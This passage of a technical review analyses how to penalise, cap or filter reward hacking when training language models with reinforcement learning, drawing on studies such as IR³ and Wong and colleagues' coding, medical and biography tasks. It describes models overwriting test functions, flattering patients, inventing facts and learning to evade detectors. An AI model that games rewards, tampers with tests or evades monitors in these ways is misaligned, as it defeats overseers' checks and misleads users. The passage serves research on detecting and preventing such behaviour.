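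Li and colleagues prove that if both the policy and the multiplier use such predictions, the last step converges to the solution over all possible policies. For a neural network, it converges to a region around the solution whose size depends on the errors in the updates.

They also tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model with a dual step-size of 0.5, which they chose to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the standard version ended with worse safety. This is evidence that the optimistic version tolerates bad settings, but it is little evidence of how the two compare when the standard method is properly tuned. The evaluation also relied on the same kind of learned scores as the training.

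Belouadah and colleagues add a squared penalty that applies only while the policy exceeds the cap. To avoid overshooting, they weaken it where a small change in the policy would change the constraint value a lot. Because the penalty is zero within the cap, it can bring the policy back there faster without changing which solutions are optimal.

### Charging only for the excess

A developer can also keep the weight fixed and apply it only to the part of the average that exceeds the cap:

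maximise E[clean reward] − β · KL − κ · max(0, E[exploit score] − ε)

This is an exact penalty, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt it from their criticism because it keeps the cap in the objective. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the capped problem for any finite κ at least as large as the largest multiplier at the solution.

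In the three-answer example from the previous section, a cap of 0.199 had a multiplier of about 1.23. Setting κ to 2 or 200, both above that multiplier, would give exactly the capped policy, with the useful long answer at 34.4%. An ordinary penalty weight of 5 cut that answer to 7.5%. If κ is only 1, the average exploit score stays at 0.224, because the gain from exceeding the cap still outweighs the penalty.

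This works because the penalty has a sharp corner at the cap. The penalty is flat below the cap, and as soon as the exploit score exceeds the cap, it rises by κ per unit. A smooth penalty, such as (ρ/2) times the squared excess, has no corner. Its slope is ρ times the excess, which is zero at the cap, so the policy has to stay slightly over the cap to keep the slope near 1.23. In the example, the policy settles about 0.011 above the cap with ρ = 100 and about 0.001 above with ρ = 1,000, and no finite ρ removes the excess completely.

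The multiplier reliably indicates how large κ must be only when there is no duality gap. In the cosine problem with a cap of 0.5, the multiplier is 0.577, but κ must exceed 1.73. With κ = 1, the penalty at x = π/2 is 0.5 and there is no other loss, so the total is lower than the loss of 0.866 at the correct answer.

The largest multiplier is also hard to know in advance. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) calls it intractable to estimate and uses κ = 5 throughout, which worked across its six tasks. In the language-model version from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the penalty has a fixed weight whenever the average cost in a batch exceeds the limit, and is zero otherwise. This avoids an oscillating multiplier, but the penalty switches on and off abruptly, and noise in a batch can trigger the switch. A very large κ then makes each correction drastic.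 Belouadah and colleagues similarly warn that penalty methods need careful tuning, because a poorly chosen factor leads to either persistent violations or too much caution.

### What an average leaves open

A cap on the average exploit score doesn't limit individual responses, so a policy can meet a cap of 0.2 by scoring 2.0 on 10% of prompts and 0 on the rest. A single multiplier applies the same penalty per unit of exploit score on every prompt, so the exploit is most likely to remain on the prompts where it comes with the largest gain in clean reward.

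If the developer instead penalises each response's excess, as Peng and colleagues do, a limit of 0.2 per response gives this policy an average excess of 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, so the penalty still applies. But an average excess can't be negative, so updates based on it can raise the multiplier but never lower it. Peng and colleagues set an upper limit on the multiplier to stop it growing too fast.

A limit on each response also requires a more carefully chosen threshold. In the three-answer example, the useful long answer has an exploit score of 0.5 and the padded one 2.0. A per-response limit of 0.2 would rule out both, whereas an average cap of 0.199 lets the useful one appear 34.4% of the time. Raising the per-response limit to 0.5 would rule out only the padded answer. The useful long answer would appear about half the time, and the average exploit score would be 0.249, which is higher than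 under the average cap, but the padded answer would never appear.

Under a KL penalty, a large weight can make the padded answer very rare, but no finite weight removes it entirely, for the same reason that no finite weight matches an average cap of zero.

*SafeRL-Kit* (2022) reports a related trade-off in driving simulations. Giving each situation its own multiplier, calculated by a second network, offers stricter safety guarantees than using one multiplier for the average, but the second network tends to oscillate and become unstable. The paper instead proposes a fixed exact penalty for each situation.

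### How detector errors change the cap

Suppose the exploit score is a flag from a detector, and the developer allows at most 3% of responses to be flagged. The figures below come from assumed error rates, not measurements.

If the detector catches 30% of exploits and never flags an honest response, a policy that exploits the reward on 10% of responses has a flag rate of 3%. This meets a 3% cap, so the multiplier stops rising. Training may also favour exploits that the detector misses. If the detector's catch rate falls to 10%, the policy can exploit the reward on 30% of responses and still meet the cap.

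A cap set below the detector's false-positive rate penalises even a policy that never exploits the reward model. If the false-positive rate is 5% and the cap is 3%, a completely honest policy exceeds the cap by two percentage points. At a dual step-size of 0.5, the multiplier rises by 0.01 with every update and reaches 10 after 1,000 updates. The policy can lower its flag rate only by giving up honest responses that the detector flags. Wong and colleagues set their probe's threshold to target a 5% false-positive rate, so a 3% cap on such a probe would be a mistake.

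Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that keeps growing often means the constraint can't be satisfied. This warning is useful but may be temporary here, because the multiplier levels off and training looks successful once the policy has dropped enough legitimate behaviour to bring the flag rate down to 3%.

With both kinds of error, the flag rate is 5% plus a quarter of the exploitation rate. A cap of 5% would require no exploitation, and a cap of 7.5% would allow 10%. To choose a cap sensibly, the developer needs to measure both error rates on the current policy's responses, and measure them again as the policy changes.

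The same errors affect a fixed weight, but they can't increase it. If each flag subtracts η from the reward, the average penalty is 0.30η for an exploit and 0.05η for an honest response. An exploit worth one extra point of reward therefore still scores higher on average than an honest response if η is below 4. Exploits that the detector never catches keep their extra reward at any weight.

Learned exploit scores make such errors. Beigi and colleagues' score ranks a random hacked response above a random clean one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the exploit.

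### Adding a constant to the exploit score

Adding a constant k to every exploit score changes what a cap allows, but not the policy under a fixed penalty. A cap of ε then has the effect that a cap of ε − k had before.

In the three-answer example, with a cap of 0.199, small constants lead to very different policies:

| Constant added | Equivalent cap on the original score | Multiplier | Useful long answer |
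|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.499 | 0 | 44.3% |
| 0 | 0.199 | 1.23 | 34.4% |
| +0.1 | 0.099 | 2.81 | 19.5% |
| +0.2 | −0.001 | grows without limit | falls towards 0% |

With a fixed penalty weight of 1, the useful long answer stays at 36.7% in all four cases.

This is a practical concern when the exploit score comes from a reconstructed reward, as it does for Beigi and colleagues. They infer a reward by training a model to pick out the one response from the RLHF-trained policy among several from the baseline. That choice depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all the scores for a prompt leaves the training loss unchanged. The data therefore determine the reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt.

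When they split the reward, the exploit score may include some of that arbitrary amount, depending on which features carry it. They also add the leftover constant to the exploit score. So an exploit score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a response has no exploits.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can lead to the same policy, and argue that their method needs only a reward that explains the observed behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of a fixed penalty, because the per-prompt constants by which these rewards can differ don't affect it. It doesn't justify a cap, which moves with the average of those constants and can shift again if the mix of prompts changes.

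Setting the cap as a percentage of the original exploit score solves the problem of scale but only partly solves the problem of an added constant. At 20%, adding k to the score raises the cap by 0.2k and the average by k. In the example, a constant of 0.25 makes the cap impossible to meet. Huang and colleagues' constraint on the change from the reference model's average still works when the constants differ between prompts, as long as both averages use the same prompts.

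## A direct comparison on features found inside a reward model

Beigi and colleagues test a fixed penalty, a cap and complete removal on the same learned exploit features. Their method, IR³ (Interpretable Reward Reconstruction and Rectification), repairs a language model that has already learned to exploit its reward. It infers a reward from the model's behaviour, splits that reward into features, and retrains the model with the suspect features removed, penalised or capped.

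### Reconstructing the reward

The method needs the trained model and its baseline, meaning the same model before reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the researchers take one answer from the trained model and four from the baseline. A small network gives each answer a score R, and they train it to make this fraction as large as possible:

exp(R of the trained model's answer) / sum of exp(R) over all five answers

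If the trained model's answer scores 2 and the other four score 0, the fraction is 65%, compared with 20% for a random guess.

The formula follows from the KL-penalised solution described earlier. If reinforcement learning multiplied each answer's baseline probability by exp(R) and rescaled the results, then by Bayes' rule this fraction is the probability that the chosen answer came from the trained model. The baseline probabilities and the rescaling factor cancel out. R therefore measures how much more likely reinforcement learning made an answer, compared with other answers to the same prompt.

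To check the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B models on five known reward models, then tried to recover each reward from the trained models' behaviour alone. In 84% to 88% of answer pairs, the same answer scored higher under the reconstructed reward as under the original. They also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards, and GPT-4 preferred these models' answers to the original models' answers in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

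That is good evidence that the reconstruction captures most of what the model learned. But it disagrees with the original reward on about one pair in seven, and the repair relies entirely on the reconstruction.

### Splitting it with a sparse autoencoder

Just before it outputs a score, the reward network represents each answer as a list of 2,048 numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret one at a time because a single number can contribute to many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any one answer.

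It has two parts. The encoder turns the activations h into feature strengths f, sets negative values to zero, and keeps only the k largest. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those few features:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here dᵢ is the activation pattern that feature i represents, and b is a fixed offset. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ. Because only k features can be active, this error is lowest when each feature captures a pattern that recurs across many answers.

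Researchers first used sparse autoencoders to study language models such as GPT-2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built one into a reward model. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as there are activations in the layer it takes as input, and only about 0.3% of the features are active at once. One feature responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy.

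Features are useful here because the reward network's last step is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so replacing h with ĥ gives

R ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + C

where ωᵢ is the reward that one unit of feature i adds and C is a constant. Every answer's reward then becomes a sum of contributions from individual features. A small rebuilding error can still change the reward a lot if it falls on heavily weighted activations, so Beigi and colleagues also train the autoencoder to reproduce the reward itself.

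### Choosing the exploit features

The next step requires 100 to 500 answers already identified as hacked. For each feature, the researchers compare its average contribution on those answers with its usual contribution. They flag the feature if that average is positive and more than two standard deviations above the usual level.

Suppose a feature usually contributes 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If it averages 0.25 on the hacked answers, it is three standard deviations above normal, so the method flags it. If it averages 0.18, it is only 1.6 standard deviations above normal, so it stays in the clean reward.

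To check the threshold, they repeatedly drew random sets of ordinary answers, each the same size as the hacked set, and counted how often a feature scored as high by chance. The features above the threshold passed this test at the 5% level, after a correction for testing many features at once. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) had used a similar comparison between hacked and normal reasoning steps to find exploit features in a reward model.

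In a setting where the model had learned to write too much, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o labelled them from the passages that activated them most strongly:

- 8 for verbose elaboration
- 6 for redundant restatement
- 5 for unnecessary caveats
- 3 for list-like padding

It flagged 19 features in a second setting, where the model refused too often. Seven were for refusal templates, seven for deference and hedging, and five for phrases that invoke safety.

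These labels make sense, but they don't show that the features respond only to exploits. GPT-4o labelled the features using passages from the hacked answers, so a feature that also responds to useful elaboration could still get the label "verbose elaboration". The method may also flag any feature that correlates with length, including one for useful detail, if the hacked answers are much longer than the ordinary answers they are compared with. Comparing them with good answers of the same length would be a stricter test.

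The exploit score is the sum of the flagged features' contributions and the constant C. Feature strengths can't be negative and every flagged feature adds to the reward, so no answer's exploit score can fall below C.

### The four remedies

Beigi and colleagues then retrain the model in four ways:

- Method A maximises the clean reward alone.
- Method B adds a fixed penalty on the exploit score.
- Method C replaces the fixed penalty with a cap, typically 10–20% of the original exploit score.
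- Method D, distillation, fine-tunes the model on its own best answers after filtering out exploits, as described earlier. It samples 16 answers per prompt and ranks them using η = 1.

Methods A and B amount to editing the weights in the reward formula. A sets each flagged feature's weight ω to zero, while B replaces it with −ηω. Zhang and colleagues point out that such edits have no effect on answers where the feature is inactive.

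Distillation costs much less, at 5–10 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model compared with 20–50 for the other three, because it requires no reinforcement learning.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the remedies in a synthetic setting with a known gold reward and in the length and refusal settings described above. They also tested existing defences, including a stronger KL penalty and a length penalty.

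| Training method | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold | Benign prompts refused | Length-matched win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 50.0% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 54.8% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% | 56.2% |
| A: clean reward only | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 63.5% |
| B: fixed penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 67.2% |
| C: cap | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 68.5% |
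| D: distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 71.8% |

Each row combines results from three experiments. The first two measures come from the synthetic setting, the third from the refusal setting and the last from the length setting.

The fixed penalty and the cap performed almost equally well. The penalty did slightly better on gold reward, the gap and refusals, while the cap did slightly better on win rate. The average proxy reward (the gold reward plus the gap) was 4.79 with the penalty and 4.80 with the cap, compared with 5.38 after ordinary training.

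On these four measures, ignoring the exploit features achieved between 78% and 86% of the fixed penalty's improvement over ordinary training. So finding the features mattered more than choosing between a penalty and a cap.

Neither method seems to have over-suppressed refusals. The model refused 89.8% of harmful prompts after ordinary training, 91.2% with the penalty and 90.9% with the cap. The length results are less reassuring, because neither length measure would show whether a repaired model leaves out useful detail. The win rate compares answers of the same length, and the other measure counts answers that are both longer and worse than the alternatives.

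The length penalty achieved only 36% to 43% of the fixed penalty's improvement. This is weak evidence against length penalties in general, because Beigi and colleagues report only one strength, 0.0005, and note that the method needs careful tuning. They describe the length penalty as applying only to verbosity, but it also cut benign refusals by 6.6 percentage points, which they don't explain.

They also describe the ranking as consistent, with B and C about equal, then A, then D. But distillation has the highest length-matched win rate in their results, at 71.8%, so either the ranking isn't consistent or that figure is wrong.

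### Why a penalty can beat ignoring the features

Part of the advantage of B and C over A may come from the KL penalty. The reference model for this penalty is usually the model from before reinforcement learning. Here it is the trained model, which already exploits the reward, so the penalty discourages moving away from the exploit during repair.

The closed form from earlier shows the effect. If the reconstruction is exact, the trained model's probabilities are the baseline's multiplied by exp(clean + exploit). Retraining on the clean reward alone then gives

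baseline probability × exp((1 + 1/β) · clean + exploit)

The exploit score keeps its full effect, and the clean reward gains weight. Two answers with equal clean rewards keep the same relative odds that they had in the hacked model. Under a fixed penalty, the result becomes

baseline probability × exp((1 + 1/β) · clean + (1 − η/β) · exploit)

Here the penalty cancels the exploit's effect when η equals β.

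Of the two answers from the start, the concise one has a clean reward of 2.0 and an exploit score of 0.2, and the padded one has 1.8 and 1.0. If the baseline was equally likely to give either, ordinary training makes the padded answer 1.8 times as likely as the concise one. With β = 0.1, the starting value in these experiments, retraining on the clean reward makes the concise answer 4.1 times as likely as the padded one. A penalty weight of 0.1 raises this ratio to 9.0, and a weight of 1 raises it to about 12,000.

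Real training won't reach these exact ratios, but they suggest that clean-reward training would have done better with the baseline as its reference, because using the baseline would remove the exploit's effect completely. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a penalty from the effect of the choice of reference.

### What the near-tie between B and C means

Because caps and weights match in the idealised setting, we would expect a near-tie if the chosen η and ε happened to be roughly equivalent. The result is little evidence of which method is easier to use or more reliable.

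To judge that, we would need to know how the researchers chose the settings. They don't report the value of η for method B or compare results across different values. They give a typical range for the cap, but not the exact values, the dual step-size or how the multiplier changed over time. Their additional experiments vary the amount of data, the size of the reward network, the number of baseline answers and the underlying language model, but these all concern the reconstruction.

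Their claim that the cap removes the need to tune η by hand therefore rests on the update rule rather than on experimental evidence. If one value of η worked in all three settings, the fixed penalty needed little tuning. If they searched for a new value in each setting, the cap may have saved a lot of work, but only if ε and the dual step-size didn't need a similar search.

The results for the remedies also lack confidence intervals, although the researchers report them for the reconstruction experiments, which they say they repeated with three random seeds. The difference in benign refusals between the penalty and the cap is 0.6 percentage points. Each method would have to be tested on about 17,000 independently drawn prompts for a difference that small to exceed two standard errors. About 1,000 prompts per method would be enough for the 2.6-point difference between the penalty and clean-reward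 training. Neither estimate accounts for variation between training runs.

B and C beat A in all three settings, so that advantage is more believable than the order of B and C, which could easily change in another run. The reporting is also careless in places. For example, the KL divergence for the default reconstruction is 0.021 in one table and 0.21 in another.

### Does the cap guarantee anything?

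Beigi and colleagues write that the adaptive multiplier provides "a guarantee that hacking stays below ε at convergence". A simple argument supports a narrow version of this claim, that the policy meets the cap once the multiplier stops changing. If the multiplier has settled at a positive value, the average exploit score must equal the cap, or the next update would change the multiplier. If it has settled at zero, the average must be at or below the cap.

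Getting the capped optimisation to settle is difficult because the constant C in the exploit score could make the cap impossible to meet, and the multiplier may oscillate.

In these experiments, β also changes during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which could conflict with the cap. Suppose the hacked model uses an exploit in half of its answers, each with an exploit score of 1. A cap at 20% of the original average allows the exploit in only 10% of answers. Reaching that rate requires a KL divergence of at least 0.37 from the hacked model. If the target is 0.2, the policy can't meet both the target and the cap. The multiplier would keep rising to enforce the cap, while β would keep rising to reduce the KL divergence.

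A higher β also weakens the fixed penalty, so the effective strength of Method B's penalty varies with β even though its nominal weight is constant. Beigi and colleagues don't report the KL target or how β changed.

Even if training settles, the guarantee applies to the average exploit score, not to hacking itself. Wahi makes the general point that a constraint's guarantee depends on the quantity it controls. Here that quantity comes from a reconstructed reward and a set of flagged features, and during retraining the policy may produce answers unlike those used to build either. The policy could also switch to an exploit whose features remain in the clean reward, which would increase the training reward without raising the exploit score. Individual answers can also exceed the limit, because it applies only to the average.

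Beigi and colleagues don't report the average exploit score after training with the cap, so it's unclear whether the policy met the cap. The repair did help, since the gap between proxy and gold reward was smaller.

### Later evidence on the weight

As of October 2026, no later study seems to have replicated this comparison or otherwise tested both a fixed penalty and a cap on the same features inside a reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders to find unreliable features, but leaves monitoring them during policy training to future work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* extends the penalty approach by adding penalties as training reveals new exploits.

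Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) provide the best later evidence on how much η needs to vary, in *HARVE*. They edited eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. For each model, they compared good answers with hacked versions that it had wrongly preferred, and found the directions in its activations that separated the two. They kept the hacked versions in the training examples about as long as the good ones, which avoids the length problem in IR³'s comparison with ordinary answers.

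They then subtracted α times the part of the reward that lay along those directions. Setting α to 1 removes that part, and a higher value penalises it, so α − 1 plays the same role as η in method B. They tried values of α from 0 to 3 and chose the one that best balanced resistance to hacks with general accuracy for each model. The chosen values ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, equivalent to an η between 0.10 and 1.50.

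That 15-fold range supports the claim that a good penalty weight doesn't transfer well between reward models. All eight values are above 1, which agrees with Beigi and colleagues' finding that penalising exploit features works better than ignoring them. But several weights may have worked almost equally well for a given model, and Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of the edited rewards.

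On the types of hack they targeted, the edits made the reward models prefer the good answer more often, by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The edits also showed signs of over-suppression. Three of the eight models became up to 1.9 points worse on other types of hack, and one model's accuracy on hard mathematics comparisons fell from 36.2% to 28.9%.

A separate study from the IR³ group, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), did train policies at different strengths. It multiplied each reward by the detector's estimated probability that the answer was genuine, raised to a power γ. A γ of 2 worked best against length exploitation and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), and a γ of 3 worked best against cheating on coding tests.

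At those settings, genuine answers kept 79% to 82% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. Higher values reduced hacking further but began to suppress genuine behaviour. This method multiplies the reward rather than subtracting from it, so γ can't be converted into η. The results still show that the best strength can depend on the exploit as well as on the reward model.

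## Experiments and reports on penalising detected exploits

The IR³ comparison doesn't report any penalty weights, so it doesn't show how hard they are to choose. Wong and colleagues varied the weight. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks in which it learned to exploit the reward without being prompted to.

- In the coding task, the model earned 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. It could also pass by replacing the function that ran the tests.
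- In the medical task, it earned 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer, and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's own suggestion.
- In the biography task, the number of facts counted double in the reward, so the model could gain by inventing them.

They repeated each set-up with ten random seeds and tried both probes and language-model judges as detectors. They varied the penalty weight only when using probes in the coding task, with penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6 points (0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for passing the tests). In some runs they subtracted the same amount from every flagged answer, and in others they subtracted an amount proportional to the probe's score.

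### The break-even penalty

A penalty removes the incentive to hack only if a hack then earns less, on average, than an honest attempt. Suppose the detector flags a share r of hacks (its recall) and a share f of honest attempts (its false-positive rate), and each flag costs p points:

average for a hack = hack reward − r · p  
average for an honest attempt = honest reward − f · p

The honest attempt earns more when

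p > (hack reward − honest reward) / (r − f)

This works only if the detector flags hacks more often than honest attempts (r > f). If the two rates are equal, a penalty of any weight lowers both averages by the same amount and so doesn't help.

In the coding task, a successful hack earns 3.5. The model was solving about 35% of problems when hacking became common, so an honest attempt earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0, or 1.55. If a detector correctly classifies 90% of hacks and 90% of honest attempts, it flags 90% of hacks and 10% of honest attempts. To make hacking less rewarding than an honest attempt, the penalty for a flagged attempt must exceed the reward gap divided by the difference in flag rates, which is 1.95 / 0.8, or about 2.4. With a penalty of 3, a hack earns an average of 0.8 and an honest attempt 1.25.

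Wong and colleagues give the same two figures for a simulated detector that makes random errors. They say the detector wrongly flags 10% of correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 is right only if it also flags 10% of failed honest attempts.

Applying the formula to the error rates that they measured before training gives very different penalties:

| Detector in the coding task | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Break-even penalty |
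|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 as judge | 87% | 4.7% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 235B as judge | 67% | 3.5% | 3.1 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 4.7 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 16.0 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 4.0 |

The default penalty of 3 was too low for the probe at any of these thresholds, and slightly too low for Qwen3 235B, the judge in most experiments. This fits the results, since in most runs with the standard probe or judge the model still learned to hack and ended with performance close to the untrained model's.

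Error rates measured before training can be too optimistic. The biography probe flagged 68% of hallucinated biographies in its test data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hallucinate. In the coding task, a detector with 30% recall and 5% false positives would need a penalty above 7.8, larger than any tested.

The biography probe was worse because, at the same threshold, it had also flagged 32% of honest biographies in the test data. If that rate held during training, the probe flagged honest biographies at least as often as invented ones, and no penalty could have worked.

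Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it while still exploiting the reward, so the detector's recall has to be measured throughout training. Two judges, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B, had nearly the same error rates before training, but the accuracy of GLM 5.1, the more capable of the two, fell less during training. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B.

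### Penalties that are too small or too large

Penalties with a low weight or low recall didn't reduce hacking. To compare set-ups, Wong and colleagues divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps. Set-ups with a higher ratio tended to have a smaller share of runs that ended in hacking or collapse (correlation −0.65).

The heaviest penalties caused some runs to degenerate, meaning that the model solved less than half as many problems as before training, without any clear hacking. This happened in 40% of runs with a proportional penalty and a weight of 2. The average penalty at the start of these runs was close to 3 points, about as much as the reward for a correct solution, so most answers to a prompt could have a negative total. An answer that made no attempt at the problem, such as a function that returned its input, received almost no penalty.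 It therefore ranked above genuine attempts that failed, and training reinforced it.

This suggests an upper limit on the penalty as well as a lower one. Code that compiles but doesn't attempt the problem earns 0.5. If the detector never flags such code, an honest attempt earns more only when 1.55 − f · p is above 0.5, so the penalty p must be below 1.05 / f.

At the probe's standard threshold, workable penalties range from 4.7 to 10.9. At the loose threshold, stopping hacks requires a penalty of at least 4.0, but the upper limit is 2.6, so no penalty makes honest attempts the best option. In general, a workable range exists only if the false-positive rate is lower than the recall multiplied by the share of problems the model can solve.

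With a proportional penalty, the average scores of hacks and honest attempts replace r and f. In the runs with a weight of 2, answers must have averaged a score of about 0.5 at the start, because the maximum penalty was 6 and the average was about 3. If honest attempts score 0.5, the upper limit is 2.1, far below the weight those runs used. A proportional penalty lowers the reward for nearly all honest answers, most of which a flat penalty with a threshold would leave unpenalised.

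These limits are only a rough guide because they compare averages. One run with the loose threshold avoided hacking entirely, even though hacking yields more reward on average at the default penalty. This may be because a policy that rarely hacks has few chances to learn that hacking increases its reward.

Degeneration was also rare, affecting 12 of the study's 670 runs, and two of those came from a different change to the reward. Wong and colleagues recommend a sensitive detector even if it produces many false positives. The formula partly supports this, since moving from the strict to the loose threshold cuts the break-even penalty from 16.0 to 4.0. However, the loose threshold also makes the model more likely to give up on hard problems.

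### Why the right weight keeps moving

The reward gap between a hack and an honest attempt depends on how often the model can solve the problem. If we measure the penalty as a multiple of the reward for passing the tests, the break-even formula for the coding task becomes

multiple > (1 − solve rate) / (r − f)

With the 90%-accurate detector, removing the incentive to hack takes a penalty multiple of 0.81 for a model that solves 35% of problems, and 1.19 on problems that it solves only 5% of the time. A multiple of 1 is therefore enough on problems that the model solves more than 20% of the time, but not on harder ones.

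Experiments support the link between hacking and problem difficulty. With no detector in place, the model learned to hack in all of Wong and colleagues' runs on the hard problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested the same idea more directly, using a similar coding task and two other small models. They limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and found that hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower.

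The necessary weight therefore changes during training, which makes it hard to tune by hand. It falls as the model learns to solve more problems, and rises if the detector starts missing more hacks. A multiplier can adjust during training, but it responds only to the exploits that the detector catches.

Both studies used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws several answers to the same prompt and normalises their rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This changes how strongly a penalty affects training, though not which answers have higher rewards.

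Suppose a prompt has 16 answers, of which eight are hacks worth 3.5 and eight are failed honest attempts worth 0.5. A perfect detector then gives these results:

| Penalty | Reward for a hack | Hack after normalisation | Failed attempt after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −2.5 | −1 | +1 |

A penalty of 1.5 has no effect here, because training reinforces the hacks just as strongly as it would without one. Raising the penalty from 6 to 60 would also make no difference.

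If four of the eight honest attempts had been correct and earned 3.5, a penalty of 1.5 would put the hacks exactly at the group's average. Training would then no longer reinforce them, and the correct answers would score +1.4. The same penalty weight can therefore stop training from reinforcing hacks on problems the model sometimes solves, but have no effect on problems it never solves.

Normalisation solves one problem with fixed weights. If a developer doubles both the reward and the penalty, the normalised values stay the same, so only the ratio between them matters. But if every answer in a group has the same small fault, normalisation cancels the penalty for it, because the penalty lowers every reward equally.

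### Dropping flagged answers instead

A developer can leave flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. Honest answers then never lose points to a false alarm, although the model has fewer of them to learn from. But dropping answers never removes the incentive to hack, because any hack the detector misses still scores the full 3.5.

Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to remove every true hack from training, but hacking still emerged with four of the ten seeds. They counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the test function and didn't also solve the problem. Answers that did both kept their full reward, so replacing the tests became more common. A filter with perfect labels can therefore still fail if its definition of an exploit is too narrow.

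For probes, they still recommend dropping flagged answers rather than penalising them, with a threshold sensitive enough to catch borderline cases. Dropping answers brought no benefit with judges.

They then applied what they had learned to the medical and biography tasks. They made the detectors more sensitive and replaced the hardest prompts with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable model when the detector was a judge, and dropped flagged answers when it was a probe.

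In the medical task, sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. Before these changes, the probe hadn't reduced sycophancy. In tests, it had flagged 18% of sycophantic answers and 10% of other answers, so its penalty barely distinguished between them.

The incentive to agree with the patient was also stronger than the rewards for individual answers suggest. Wong and colleagues call sycophancy a suboptimal strategy because a correct answer earns twice as much as a wrong one that agrees with the patient. But half of the patients' suggestions were correct, so always agreeing could earn an average reward of 0.75. The untrained model answered only about a quarter of the training questions correctly on its own.

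In the biography task, the improved judge cut hallucination by 86.2 percentage points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. But only 32% of the facts in the biographies written after training with the judge were correct, compared with 49% when the model trained without the loophole.

Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance. The medical judge is nearly an exception, since they report no loss compared with the unmonitored model. None of these improvements came from a better penalty weight, which suggests a developer may gain more from improving the detector and the training data.

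### Small penalties with an exact detector

Penalties can be much smaller when the detector makes no mistakes. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test. It earns a reward of 1 if the test passes, even if it tampered with the files to make that happen. Checking the arithmetic against the original problem shows whether the model solved it.

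They first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to cheat. After reinforcement learning, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96% of its answers when it always chose the most likely next token. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for each cheat, so cheating still received some reward, but less than a real solution.

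All three penalties kept cheating below 20%, and larger ones suppressed it more. The share of problems the model genuinely solved kept rising. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, by contrast, a penalty of half the correctness reward failed.

With a perfect detector, the break-even penalty here is 1 minus the solve rate. A penalty of 0.25 is enough if the model can solve more than 75% of problems. At a solve rate of 35%, the penalty would need to exceed 0.65. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, the model's solve rate reached about 78%, so even the smallest penalty could plausibly be enough by the end of training.

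The effect carried over to other coding problems. With larger penalties, the share of test-passing answers that involved cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and from 14% to 3% on harder LeetCode problems. These figures are less certain because they rely on a language-model judge, whose agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

Telling the model not to tamper with the test reduced cheating faster than a penalty did, but it hurt the solve rate more. The solve rate settled near 40% with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a stricter one. Removing the cheating examples beforehand worked best, keeping cheating near zero throughout. That requires someone to check every example for correctness once, whereas the penalty needs only a program that compares files before and after each answer.

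An exact detector is possible here because every cheat involves editing a file. Few exploits of a learned reward leave such clear evidence, so these results show what a penalty can do under nearly ideal conditions.

### Subtracting from the reward or multiplying it

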